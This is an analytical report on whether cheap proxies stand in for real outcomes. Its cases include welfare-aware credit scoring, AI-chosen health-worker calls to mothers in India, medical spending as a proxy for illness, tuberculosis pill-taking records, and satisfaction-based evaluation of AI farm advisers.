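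A lender learns about p from every loan it makes. In *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (2024), which studies a Nigerian phone lender, a model predicts whether an applicant is a high risk from only 15 features of her phone records. The study counts the revenue on a repaid loan as profit and assumes that on a default the lender loses the whole loan and the interest the money could have earned elsewhere. According to *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), Kenyan lenders have responded to default rates as high as 40 percent by relying more on algorithmic credit scoring and adding new kinds of data.

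Lenders don't accumulate a record of w in this way, because w is a treatment effect and depends on what would have happened without the loan. To estimate it, a lender has to randomly approve some applicants and refuse similar ones, then ask both groups how they are doing. In the Nigerian trial described in the previous section, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues planned to phone each person 4 to 20 weeks after the application (*Welfare Impacts of Micro-Loans in Nigeria*, 2020). Interviewers surveyed 984 applicants from the automatic-approval group and 634 from the comparison group, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users*. Even then, the data show only average differences between groups, so a model has to infer the effect on each person.

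Poor predictions of w can make the combined rule lower welfare. Rolf and colleagues show that the loss from imperfect scores is at most (1 − α) times the average error in p plus α times the average error in w. Raising α therefore makes the lender rely more on w, its weaker score. They tested this with data on abalone, a shellfish, treating the harvest of older animals as better for welfare because it is more sustainable. The rule still produced a useful trade-off when it was trained on 33 animals, but with 16, any α above zero lowered welfare. A lender would need far more data than this, because it can't measure borrower welfare as directly as a biologist can measure an abalone's age.

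Choosing the applicants with the highest predicted gains also leads a lender to overestimate those gains. Suppose a loan would have no effect on any of 100 applicants, but the model predicts a $10 gain for half of them and a $10 loss for the rest. A lender that approves everyone with a predicted gain will expect 50 people to gain $10 each, but none of them will gain anything. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) call this the winner's curse in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, and explain that gains predicted for an optimized policy often fail to appear in later tests. It is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it affects welfare scores as much as any other target.

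It may also be hard to predict who gains from credit. *Understanding the Distributional Aspects of Microcredit Expansions* (2020) used machine learning to look for which households gained or lost in three randomized trials of microcredit. It found no effect on consumption, either on average or for particular groups. Effects on business profits seemed to vary among households, but this result depended on which algorithm the researchers used.

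### Welfare scores for a Nigerian lender

*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023) applies the rule to the 1,618 people surveyed in the Nigerian trial. Profit is the amount a customer repaid minus the amount borrowed, not counting the lender's fixed costs. Welfare is the trial's wellbeing index, measured after about three months. Two models predict profit and the effect on welfare, using only the customer's existing credit score.

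Predicted profit rises with the credit score, but the clearest predicted gains in wellbeing are among people with low scores, most of whom the lender would normally refuse. When loans are chosen only to maximize profit, average predicted welfare is negative.

Giving up a small share of profit appears to raise borrowers' predicted welfare substantially. Giving up 0.1 percent of profit raises average predicted welfare by 11 percent, and giving up 1 percent raises it by about 61 percent. A lender that moved from α = 0.1 to α = 0.5 would lose 27 percent of its profit and raise predicted welfare by almost 300 percent.

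These figures are predictions, and the lender has not tried any of the new policies. The paper gives no margin of error for the trade-off. Its stated limitations include that the data cover one lender and a short period, and that such simple models make prediction errors. The paper appeared at a workshop in 2023, and no fuller version seems to have followed.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because average welfare is close to zero on part of the frontier. If average welfare starts at 0.01 standard deviations, an 11 percent gain is about 0.001, too small for any borrower to notice. If it starts below zero, a percentage gain has no clear meaning. The paper doesn't report the starting value for the 11 percent gain.

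The evidence for the negative average at the profit-maximizing end is weaker than it looks. The trial randomized approval only for applicants below the lender's threshold, so it provides better evidence about them than about the customers a profit-maximizing lender would accept.

Regardless of these estimates, a lender can change its decisions about applicants close to the cutoff at little cost, because it expects to roughly break even on loans to them. Whether borrowers gain much depends on how well the lender can tell which of these applicants a loan would help.

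### Profit targeting in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia

Lenders may be more tempted to use better algorithms to raise profits than to improve borrower welfare. In *Profits and Social Impacts*, Athey, Fava and colleagues (2026) estimated the effects of scoring loans for profit, using data from microcredit trials in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia that had approved loans at random. Two of the three lenders could have raised their average profit margin on loans by 7 to 9 percentage points, but they would have excluded more women and more lower-income households.

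*Profits and social impacts*, a summary by the research library Altiorem, identifies the two lenders as those in South Africa and the Philippines. The simulated policy lends only to the top third of applicants by predicted profit. In Bosnia, the models could not reliably identify the most profitable applicants.

Athey and colleagues also estimated how this targeting would affect borrowers' incomes, but the results were too imprecise to show whether incomes would rise or fall. Altiorem reports estimated gains of 18 percent in South Africa and 47 percent in the Philippines, with standard errors of 31 and 37 percent. These figures are consistent with large losses as well as very large gains.

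The lenders could limit the change in who gets credit by choosing the most profitable applicants within each fifth of the income distribution. Athey and colleagues find that this would cut the gain in profit by about half. That is much more than the 0.1 percent in the Nigerian estimate, but the two figures measure different things. The Nigerian lender would change a few decisions that hardly affect its profit, while this rule limits how far a lender can move toward more profitable borrowers.

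It also governs access to credit rather than benefit from it. Rolf and colleagues show that requiring similar approval rates for two groups is equivalent to using a combined score in which w is positive or zero for everyone in the disadvantaged group and negative or zero for everyone in the other. A quota for poorer applicants thus treats a loan as good for all of them, including applicants like B. Excluding poor women from credit harms those whom the loans would have helped and protects those who would have been left in debt. We can't determine from the income estimates which is more common.

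*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of methods for learning policies from data, describes an alternative that estimates how much each group gains. A policymaker first finds the policies under which neither group can gain without the other losing, then picks the least unfair of them. This avoids assuming that everyone benefits, but it requires the same estimates of w that Athey and colleagues found to be imprecise.

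### Who gains from a large loan in Egypt

An experiment in Egypt shows how widely w can vary among people who all repay. For *Big Loans to Small Businesses*, Bryan, Karlan and Osman (2023) worked with the Alexandria Business Association, a nonprofit microlender, and 1,004 established clients whom its loan officers had nominated as suitable for a much larger loan. The lender offered each client a loan of either twice or four times the size of their previous one, with the multiple randomly assigned.

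Every borrower in both groups eventually repaid. Those offered the larger loans paid late more often, but their late fees more than covered the cost of the delays, and Bryan and colleagues conclude that the larger loans were profitable for the lender. The estimated average effect of the larger loans on borrowers' business profits was a 9 percent increase, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

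That average combined large gains and large losses. Bryan and colleagues applied machine learning to data collected before the loan to predict how much each borrower would gain, then compared groups with different predictions. They repeatedly split the sample to test each model on borrowers whose data it hadn't been trained on.

| Effect of the larger loan | Quarter with lowest predicted gain | Quarter with highest predicted gain |
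|---|---|---|
| Monthly business profit, as a share of the control group's average | −52% | +55% |
| Number of employees | −2.2 | +2.1 |
| Monthly household spending (Egyptian pounds) | −440 (not significant) | +2,182 |

Borrowers in the lowest quarter also became 7 percentage points less likely to keep their business open. A score based on final repayment would have rated them as highly as everyone else. The experiment compared a larger loan with a smaller one, so it doesn't show that these borrowers would have been better off with no loan. The perfect repayment record may not be typical, since Egyptian borrowers who default can face prison, although the lender had agreed not to seek prison for anyone in the experiment.

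Answers to 50 statements about personality, together with tests of reasoning and attitudes to risk, could reliably separate the people who gained from those who lost. The data lenders usually collect, such as business performance, age and education, were not enough to do this. People in the lowest quarter were more likely to agree with the statement "I tend to act first and worry about consequences later." Bryan and colleagues suspect that overoptimism led them to take on too much risk once they had more money, though the experiment didn't test this explanation directly. If larger loans depended on the answers, applicants could learn to give the ones the lender wanted.

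The borrowers who did best with a large loan had done relatively badly with a smaller one. Lenders that gradually raise credit limits for customers who have done well so far may therefore give the largest loans to the people most likely to lose from them.

Loan officers would probably have made the same mistake. Before the loans went out, they expected the larger loan to increase the risk of default for 28 percent of clients in the lowest quarter and about 46 percent in the highest. Most of their income came from incentive pay, which they lost entirely if less than 97 percent of their portfolio was repaid. They did somewhat better when asked whose revenue would grow, naming 38 percent of the highest quarter and 24 percent of the lowest. The lender later began basing officers' pay on the profitability of their whole portfolio. This gives them less reason to avoid promising clients who seem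 risky, but their pay still depends on the lender's profit rather than the borrower's.

### A poverty measure in the Philippines

Giving loan officers social information does little if their pay depends on something else. In *Dangers of a Double-Bottom Line*, Karlan, Osman and Zinman (2018) studied two for-profit Philippine banks that wanted to lend to more poor people without losing money. Both banks added the Poverty Probability Index to their loan forms. The index uses ten simple questions, such as what a family's walls are made of, to estimate how likely the household is to be poor.

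The experiment covered 27 loan officers in 20 branches, all of whom used the new form. In ten randomly chosen branches, trainers explained that the questions were there to help officers find poor clients, reminded them of the bank's social mission, and told them that poverty didn't predict default after accounting for the rest of the application. In the other ten, trainers called the questions "additional household information."

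Over the next two years, officers who had heard the explanation brought in no more poor applicants than the others, though the trial was small and could have missed a difference. In both groups, officers averaged at most one poor applicant each out of more than 40. Applicants in the branches with the explanation had incomes at least a third higher than those in the other branches, and their loans had a default rate 3.4 percentage points above the other branches' 12.2 percent.

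A later survey of 68 loan officers suggests why. They tended to believe that poor borrowers were less profitable, although the banks' data showed no such pattern. Karlan and colleagues think officers may have used the questions to screen out people they considered bad risks. Officers received bonuses for making new loans and for getting them repaid, but nothing for reaching poor people, so α in the formula stayed at zero even though the banks had given them a new measure.

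The survey took place about four years after the experiment began, and most of the officers surveyed had not taken part, so this explanation is tentative. The index also measures poverty rather than the benefit of a loan, so even if the officers had recruited more poor clients, the banks would still have needed to find out whether borrowing helped those clients.

### What lenders and regulators could do

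The simplest way to use a welfare score is to consult it alongside the credit score. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit, says the Nigerian team is developing scores for this purpose. It expects people with positive welfare scores to be more likely to repay as well, which would make the scores easy for lenders to accept. But in the workshop paper, the clearest welfare gains are among people with low credit scores, which suggests the opposite. If that holds, lenders will have to decide how much profit to give up. In simulations by Rolf and colleagues, errors in w also did more damage when profit and welfare conflicted.

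A lender could start with the applicants nearest its cutoff, approving some at random and surveying them along with those it refuses. This costs little because the lender expects roughly to break even on these loans. Bastani and colleagues add a statistical reason for making modest changes. In their model, the policy most likely to pass a test of improvement over current practice stays close to it, shifting people's chances of approval rather than sorting everyone into a firm yes or no. The lender would then need to check the new policy on people whose outcomes the model hadn't used.

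Trials near the cutoff will reveal little about harm to the most profitable customers. To measure that harm directly, the lender would have to refuse some of them at random, which costs it money and denies loans to people who want them. The Egyptian design avoids refusals by giving everyone a loan and randomizing its size. The same approach could show whether a lender's higher limits harm reliable customers.

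Regulators could use welfare estimates without dictating lenders' loan decisions. *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* suggests that they could require lenders to disclose the estimates for audits or continuing supervision. An audit could compare average effects across bands of credit scores, or between first-time borrowers and those on their fifth loan, which takes less data than making an accurate prediction for each applicant.

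A lender has little reason to pay for trials that might show it should turn away profitable customers. According to Altiorem's summary, profit is easier to predict than borrower impact with current data, so lenders are likely to get better at predicting profit first. Regulators or investors with social goals may therefore have to require or pay for these trials.

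## Can engagement, adherence records or spending stand in for health?

A phone-based health service can record at almost no cost who answered, how long they stayed on the line and whether they called back, but it needs a blood test to learn whether a mother is anemic. Health services, like lenders, are therefore tempted to build their systems around the records they already have.

The Indian nonprofit ARMMAN runs mMitra, a service that phones pregnant women and new mothers each week with a recorded message of a minute or two, timed to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. About 90 percent of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and roughly 22 percent drop out within three months. Health workers also call some women themselves to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far too few workers to call everyone. From April 2022, an AI system called SAHELI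 chose which women they would call. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews the project, which served more than 350,000 mothers before it ended in 2025.

### How SAHELI chose whom to call

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team initially used a model that predicted which women were likely to drop out. Such a model can flag more women than the health workers have time to call, and it doesn't show which of them a call would help. The team replaced its first model with a restless bandit.

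"Bandit" is slang for a slot machine. In the basic bandit problem, a gambler has to decide which of several machines to play. In the restless version, each machine has a state that keeps changing even when nobody plays it. In SAHELI, each woman corresponds to a machine, and a call from a health worker corresponds to playing it.

Each week, a woman is in one of two states. She is "engaging" (s = 1) if she stayed on at least one recorded message for more than 30 seconds that week, and "not engaging" (s = 0) if she didn't. Four transition probabilities describe her behavior. They give the chance that she listens next week from each state, with and without a call. The health workers can make at most K calls a week. The system earns a reward of 1 for every woman who is engaging and 0 for everyone else, and it tries to maximize the expected total,

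E[ Σₜ βᵗ Σᵢ sᵢ,ₜ ],

where i stands for a woman, t for a week, and β is a number slightly below 1 that makes later weeks count a little less.

Finding the best schedule of calls for thousands of women is computationally out of reach, so SAHELI used a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. Imagine that the planner gets a bonus, λ, for every week it leaves a particular woman alone. With a tiny bonus it is still better to call her, and with a huge one it is better not to. Her Whittle index is the smallest bonus at which the two choices are equally good:

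W(s) = inf { λ : Q_λ(s, no call) = Q_λ(s, call) }

Here Q_λ is the expected total of listening weeks and bonuses if the planner makes that choice now and the best choices afterward. Every week, SAHELI ranked the women by this index, and health workers phoned the top K.

The index is easy to calculate for a woman who has stopped listening, if calls make no difference to women who are already listening. It is then

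W = βg / (1 − β(c − r)),

where g is how much a call raises her chance of listening next week, r is her chance of resuming without a call, and c is her chance of continuing once she has resumed. The top of the fraction measures the immediate gain, and the bottom adjusts for how long the gain lasts. With β = 0.9, three invented women compare as follows.

| Woman | Listens next week without a call | Listens next week with a call | Continues once she has resumed | Whittle index |
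|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 90% | 0.96 |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.55 |
| C | 60% | 80% | 90% | 0.25 |

A planner that called whoever was most likely to listen afterward would choose C, who would probably have started listening again anyway. One that looked only a week ahead would choose B, who would soon stop again. The index ranks A first because calling her adds the most weeks of listening. In simulations by Mate and colleagues, looking only a week ahead sometimes did worse than choosing women at random.

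Unlike the credit scores in the earlier sections, SAHELI ranked women by a treatment effect, but it used the effect of a call on their listening, not on their health. The reward also gives every woman the same welfare weight and every message the same value, so half a minute of advice on danger signs in pregnancy counts the same as half a minute on family planning.

Few women had ever received a call, so no woman's own record was long enough to estimate her four probabilities. For the first version, Mate and colleagues used the records of 4,238 earlier participants to sort them into 40 groups by how their listening changed when nobody called. They then assigned each new woman to a group using her age, education, income and other registration details.

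### Two trials of the call lists

The first trial began in April 2021, with 23,003 women divided at random into three groups. In one group, health workers called about 225 women a week from the bandit model's list. In another, they called as many women each week, in order of enrollment. In the third, they called only women who asked for a call. All three groups received the recorded messages.

The second trial compared two ways of training the model. It randomly assigned 9,000 women to three equal groups, two of which got 300 calls a week for six weeks. For one of these two groups, the team used two-stage learning, which trains a model to predict the transition probabilities as accurately as possible and then calculates the Whittle indices from its predictions. For the other, it used decision-focused learning, which Wang, Verma and colleagues developed for this kind of problem in *Scalable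 Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022). This method uses past records to estimate how much listening a given call list would have produced, and adjusts the model to raise that estimate.

| Trial | How women were chosen | Engagement drops prevented | Drops in the group without calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Order of enrollment | 101 | 1,944 |
| First | Bandit model | 622 | 1,944 |
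| Second | Bandit model trained for accurate predictions | 181 | 1,765 |
| Second | Bandit model trained for the final decision | 560 | 1,765 |

The trials count these drops in weeks rather than women. They add up the weeks in which women who were listening at the start didn't listen, then subtract the weeks in which women who weren't listening at the start did. The bandit model's 622 drops therefore amount to about 0.4 extra weeks of listening for each call made during the trial.

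In the first trial, the bandit model's advantage over no calls was statistically significant (p = 0.044), while calling in order of enrollment had no detectable effect. The evidence for a difference between the two calling methods is weaker (p = 0.098). In the first week, all of the bandit model's calls went to women who weren't listening, compared with 64 percent under the enrollment order. The model also chose only from groups whose members seemed likely to respond. It may therefore pass over a woman who rarely has the phone to herself, however much she needs the information.

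Training a model for accuracy can lead to worse choices, as it did here, because it penalizes all errors, even though only those that change who gets a call matter. Suppose a call would raise one woman's chance of listening by 30 percentage points and another's by 20. A model that predicts gains of 24 and 26 is off by only 6 points for each, but it selects the wrong woman. A model that predicts 60 and 5 is much less accurate but selects the right one. Training for accuracy favors the first model. Most of the data also come from weeks without a call, so a model can score well on accuracy while predicting the effects of calls poorly.

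Here, prediction accuracy was a proxy for listening, which was itself a proxy for health. Decision-focused learning addressed the first proxy, and the number of drops prevented tripled. It can't address the second, because it optimizes whatever reward the designers chose. Neither version of the model received any information about a mother's or a baby's health.

### Did the mothers' behavior change?

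ARMMAN and the researchers later asked mothers about their health practices. The first of these studies, *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024), found that a health worker's call led women to listen for about 7 seconds longer per message, or roughly a minute and a half over the next 12 messages.

The survey had 20 questions about knowledge and practices. The main comparison was between 218 women whose listening had improved after a call and 218 similar women from the control group. This comparison favors the calls, since women whose listening improved may differ from others in ways that also affect their answers. Even so, the difference in overall scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and it was smaller when the researchers included everyone who answered.

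In a redesigned study in 2024, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Listenership*) randomly assigned 34,453 women, in three cohorts, to a group eligible for calls or a control group. They used the decision-focused model to select women from both groups but phoned only those selected from the eligible group. They then surveyed women who had answered the health worker's call and women selected from the control group, and paired them by Whittle index. The interviewers didn't know which group a woman was in.

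Calls again improved listening. The survey had 23 questions, and Dasgupta and colleagues highlight three on which the women who got calls scored higher. The table gives these three, followed by three others, for the first two cohorts.

| Answer counted as correct | Control group | Received a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
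| Still taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
| Took the recommended calcium tablets in pregnancy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 0.993 |
| Took the recommended iron tablets in pregnancy | 83.6% | 82.7% | 0.777 |
| Baby should be fed at night | 98.2% | 96.2% | 0.103 |

If the calcium result is right, the calls led one more woman to report taking the tablets for every 16 who answered. That would be a worthwhile effect for a short conversation, since few women keep taking them after giving birth. But with 23 questions, we would expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. Even if the calls had no effect and the answers were unrelated, the chance of two or more would be roughly 30 percent. None of the results would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for asking so many questions. The evidence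 that iron use rose is about as strong as the evidence that the calls made women slightly less likely to say that babies should be fed at night.

The third cohort showed no significant difference between the groups. Dasgupta and colleagues attribute this to the cohort listening more from the start, which left less room for improvement. This explanation is plausible but post hoc, and the headline results leave this cohort out.

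Dasgupta and colleagues interpret the birth-weight result as better recall, which they value because a mother who knows the weight can tell a health worker whether her baby needs special care. But 99 percent of women in both groups said they knew their baby's weight. The scoring counted an answer as correct only if the weight was 2.5 kilograms or more, the usual threshold for a healthy birth weight. A mother who accurately remembered a weight of 2.2 kilograms would have been marked wrong, and nobody checked the weights against hospital records. The result could mean that women who got calls had heavier babies, which would be an important health benefit, but it could also be due to chance or to differences in who answered.

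Only about half of the 3,024 women phoned for the survey completed it. The group that got calls included only women who had answered the health worker's call, whereas the control group included women who would have ignored one. Women who answer the phone may also be more diligent about their health. Pairing women by Whittle index and surveying only those who answered the survey call should reduce this difference between the groups but may not remove it.

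### How far the answers can be trusted

All the answers came from the women themselves. An earlier trial of mMitra shows how much such reports can differ from official records. In *Effects of an mHealth voice message service (mMitra) on maternal health knowledge*, Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2020) studied 2,016 pregnant women in Mumbai and assigned three of every four to receive the messages. They interviewed the women and copied data from the health cards that clinics fill in.

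Ninety-six percent of the women said they had received a tetanus injection, but only 25 percent of the cards recorded one. More than 67 percent said they had taken calcium tablets during pregnancy, but no card showed that a clinic had supplied or prescribed them. The cards were probably incomplete, and women can buy tablets in a shop, so many of these reports may have been true. But a woman who has recently had a friendly call from a health worker may also be more likely to give the answer she thinks is expected.

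The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether the messages reduced anemia, which would have been direct evidence about health, but they had to abandon that comparison. *The Elusive Path Toward Measuring Health Outcomes* (Mechael, Kaonga and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 24 percent of cards in the control group and 34 percent in the message group included a hemoglobin reading. The trial did measure 22 practices. Women who got the messages did better on four of them, including giving birth in a hospital, and worse on two, including getting regular rest during pregnancy. Dasgupta and colleagues cite another mMitra trial that reported an effect on birth weight.

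Evidence from a much larger service also suggests that listening has a limited effect. Kilkari, which India's health ministry launched and ARMMAN now runs, sends families 72 weekly messages, about 90 minutes in all. *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program* (LeFevre, Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that randomly assigned 5,095 women in Madhya Pradesh to receive the messages or not. About 65 percent of those assigned to receive them heard at least half the content of the calls they answered. The messages had no detectable effect on exclusive breastfeeding, the trial's main outcome. Use of modern reversible contraception rose by 3.7 percentage points, with larger gains among the poorest women, and immunization at ten weeks rose by 2.8 points.

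If a year or more of messages changes behavior this little, the extra minute or two of listening that followed a health worker's call probably doesn't explain a six-point rise in calcium use. The call itself might, since health workers also answer women's questions. If so, SAHELI would have done better to choose women by how much they needed to talk to someone.

Verma and colleagues conclude that increased engagement led to better health behavior. The trials firmly establish that well-chosen calls increase listening. The evidence on tablets is suggestive, and the surveys include no medical tests or clinic records to show whether anyone became healthier. This does not imply that SAHELI did harm. Every woman kept receiving the messages, and the most likely effect of a poor objective was that a limited number of calls went to the wrong people.

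Engagement can also decide who stays in a program. Kilkari automatically drops women who listen to less than a quarter of the messages for six weeks, partly to avoid wasting calls on wrong or disconnected numbers. *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (Lalan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Odisha, more than half of the women who enrolled in January 2022 were dropped this way within six months. The paper proposes a system that would learn when each woman tends to answer and would direct reminders and home visits to those at risk of removal. The system's reward is the time spent listening. Calling at a convenient hour would help a woman who shares a phone with her husband, but no one could tell from the listening time which of them heard the message.

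### Medical spending as a measure of illness

Unequal access can distort a proxy even when the underlying records are accurate. Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that affected millions of patients. The algorithm predicted what each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that care costs more for sicker people.

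Spending tracks health on average, but it is also lower for people with less access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill and each needs $10,000 of treatment a year. One gets all of it, while the other, who lives far from a clinic and can't take time off work, gets $6,000 worth. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient well above the second, who would have to be two-thirds sicker to get the same score.

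Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at any given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those who qualified for extra help, and correcting the disparity would have raised their share to 46.5 percent. The algorithm could have predicted cost very accurately despite this disparity, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

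According to an article from the business school Chicago Booth, the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target. The new target combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, and it reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

This is one of the clearest cases of a better proxy, and it required no new treatment or way of measuring health. Still, patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so a count of recorded conditions could understate their needs too. The revised target also measures how ill people are rather than how much the extra help would improve their health.

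### Phone calls as a record of pills taken

Patients with tuberculosis usually have to take pills for at least six months, long after most start to feel better. Health services traditionally asked patients to come to a clinic and swallow each dose in front of a staff member, so patients lost time and wages. 99DOTS, a system that India's government program has used since 2015, lets them take the pills at home. The pills come in a custom envelope, and pushing one out reveals a hidden phone number. The patient calls it, and a computer records the dose as taken. Staff check the records to see who may have stopped.

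Thomas, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested the records in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of 99DOTS*. They made unannounced visits to 597 patients in Mumbai, Chennai and Vellore and tested their urine for isoniazid, one of the main tuberculosis drugs. The test detects almost any dose taken between 6 and 48 hours earlier. Staff can also enter doses after phoning a patient, so the researchers checked the records with and without these entries. The counts below come from a later review, *The performance of digital technologies for measuring tuberculosis medication adherence*.

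| 99DOTS record | Drug in urine (525 patients) | No drug in urine (72 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient called | 368 | 28 |
| Patient didn't call | 157 | 44 |
| Patient called or staff entered a dose | 446 | 44 |
| Neither | 79 | 28 |

When only patients' own calls were counted, the records flagged 201 people as having missed their pills, but 157 of these had taken them. Of the 72 patients with no drug in their urine, the records missed 28, who had apparently called without taking a pill. The records were right about 69 percent of patients. Assuming that everyone had taken their pills would have been right about 88 percent, but would have found nobody who needed help.

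Adding the doses that staff entered raised the share of patients classified correctly to 79 percent, but it also raised the number of missed doses that went undetected from 28 to 44. Thomas and colleagues suggest that patients may have been reluctant to tell a health worker that they had skipped their pills. *Measuring Tuberculosis Medication Adherence*, another Indian study, found the same pattern. Patients' own calls identified 70 percent of those who had missed their pills, compared with 33 percent once staff entries were included. Estimating from the pills left in the pack identified only 21 percent, so 99DOTS may still be better than some of the alternatives.

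*Implementation, feasibility, and acceptability of 99DOTS-based supervision of treatment for drug-susceptible TB* reports on 462 patients at 18 health facilities in Uganda. The median patient had taken 58.4 percent of doses according to phone calls alone, and 99.4 percent after adding doses that health workers had confirmed. Many of the added doses were probably real, since plenty of patients take their pills without calling. But when nearly everyone's record looks perfect, a nurse can't use it to find the patient who has stopped. A manager judged by recorded adherence would also find it far easier to raise the figure through data entry than through better care.

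These tools may help patients even if their records are inaccurate. Thomas and colleagues point out that a daily call might build a habit even if some calls are false. Only trials that follow patients to the end of treatment can show whether the tools help. The World Health Organization recommends electronic medication monitors as a complement to supervised treatment, although *Effectiveness of a comprehensive package based on electronic medication monitors* (Wei, Hicks and Zhang, 2024) described the existing evidence for them as inconclusive.

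The largest set of trials, a project called ASCENT, ran in Ethiopia, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania and Ukraine. Researchers randomly assigned health facilities to offer standard care or a digital tool. One tool was a pillbox with a daily reminder and a sensor that recorded each opening. The other was a label on the pill packet with a code that patients texted in each day, which was not used in Ukraine. In the Ethiopian trial, staff watched these signals on a dashboard and followed up with patients who seemed to be missing doses, according to *Facilitators and barriers to uptake of digital adherence technologies*. Patients needed access to a mobile phone to use the labels, as *Engagement With Digital Adherence Technologies as Measures of Intervention Fidelity* notes, so some of the poorest could not use them.

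The tools did not improve treatment outcomes in any of the five countries, according to *Rates and Risk Factors for On‐Treatment Mortality Among a Cohort of Adults*, a later analysis of the trial data. Jerene, van Kalmthout and colleagues (2025) published the results for the four countries other than Ethiopia in *Effect of digital adherence technologies on treatment outcomes*. One explanation is that most patients take their pills anyway, as 88 percent of those in the Indian study apparently had, which leaves few for the tools to help. Another is that staff followed the signals to the wrong patients. The results don't show which explanation is right or rule out a benefit from combining the tools with much more personal support. Even if outcomes are similar, the tools could be useful if they save patients trips to the clinic, though in some places the trials' standard care did not involve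 daily supervision at a clinic.

By 2020, well before these trials' results came out, 99DOTS had monitored more than 150,000 patients in India. KNCV's *Researchers Unveil Ground-breaking Insights on Digital Technologies in Tuberculosis Care*, a statement from the Dutch foundation that led the project, quotes its director as saying that the tools "were appreciated by all involved."

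## Do accurate answers and satisfied users show that an AI adviser helps?

People can appreciate a service that does nothing for their health or income. Yet developers of AI advisers rely heavily on users' approval, experts' ratings of the answers and usage records, all of which they can collect within weeks. Finding out whether the service has raised farmers' incomes takes at least a season and requires a comparison with farmers who didn't have it.

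### Model answers to farmers' questions

One way to check an adviser is to ask it questions that experts have already answered. Collis and colleagues describe such a test from AIEP, the Gates Foundation project behind the five prototypes in Kenya and Bihar. Agronomists in Kenya and India chose some of the questions, and the team drew others from 28,896 that users had asked. The agronomists wrote a reference answer to each, giving 114 question-and-answer pairs in English. The team put the questions to several language models, and agronomists rated the replies for factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, actionability and intelligibility.

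The agronomists rated all the models very highly, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. This suggests that the models know a good deal about farming, but it doesn't help a developer choose between them. Automatically counting the words that a reply shares with the reference answer was a poor guide to the agronomists' ratings, because good advice can be phrased in many ways. A language model acting as judge gave scores similar to the agronomists' on average, but its ratings had only a low to medium correlation with theirs.

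The team also found it hard to write challenging questions that had a single right answer. The right dose of fertilizer depends on what grew in the field before, how much the farmer has already applied, and what she can find and afford. An agronomist who sees only the question can judge whether a reply is sound in general, but not whether it suits the farmer who asked.

Typed English questions also bypass speech recognition and translation, where many errors occur. One system transcribed a Hindi word for mushrooms as the word for mosquitoes and searched for the wrong topic. Translation software translated some spellings of "paddy" as "money." Digital Green and its partners collected recordings from more than 500 farmers and built the best speech recognition then available for Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, but performance fell substantially when they added translation.

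By April 2025, Digital Green had built a larger set of 5,000 reviewed questions and answers for Bihar in English and Hindi. A larger set is more likely to include the unusual questions on which a model makes a serious mistake.

### What satisfied farmers reported

Satisfaction surveys often use a net promoter score. Users say, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely they are to recommend a service. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. When 60 Decibels surveyed about 800 farmers who had used the AIEP prototypes, the average score was about 60. The 60 Decibels benchmarks were 26 for digital farm services in Kenya and 40 in Bihar.

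The same survey found problems that the score doesn't reflect. A third of the farmers said some of the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling were more likely to say so. Half of those who hadn't applied the advice said they couldn't get or afford the inputs. Collis and colleagues acknowledge that the farmers were unusually well educated, since 30 percent had a university degree or similar qualification.

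60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) covers 450 Kenyan users of Farmer.Chat, Digital Green's chatbot. The chatbot scored 63, and 78 percent of users said their latest farming season had been "much better" because of its advice. But farmers can't know how the season would have gone without the chatbot, and the survey included no non-users for comparison. If the rains were good, some users may have credited the chatbot for a good harvest that non-users nearby also had.

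The response rate was only 19 percent, and 51 percent of those interviewed had attended a university, polytechnic or similar institution. Those interviewed gave a score of 63. If the people who didn't take part would have given a score of 30, the score for all users would be about 36, close to the firm's benchmark of 35 for farm advice in East Africa. The benchmark may have the same weakness, so comparing 63 with 35 is more informative than looking at 63 alone.

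Farmers' confidence in their decisions depended surprisingly little on whether they had tried the advice. Of those who said they had applied all of it, 85 percent felt "much more confident" about their farming decisions, compared with 79 percent of those who said they had applied none.

60 Decibels also combines opinions into an index of "meaningful use," which it describes as predictive of impact. To count as a meaningful user, a farmer must give a recommendation score of 9 or 10, say that the service meets most or all of her needs, and report a much better season because of it. Sixty-one percent of Farmer.Chat users qualified, compared with a Kenyan benchmark of 27 percent. All three parts depend on what the farmer thinks of the service, so the index isn't independent evidence that the service works.

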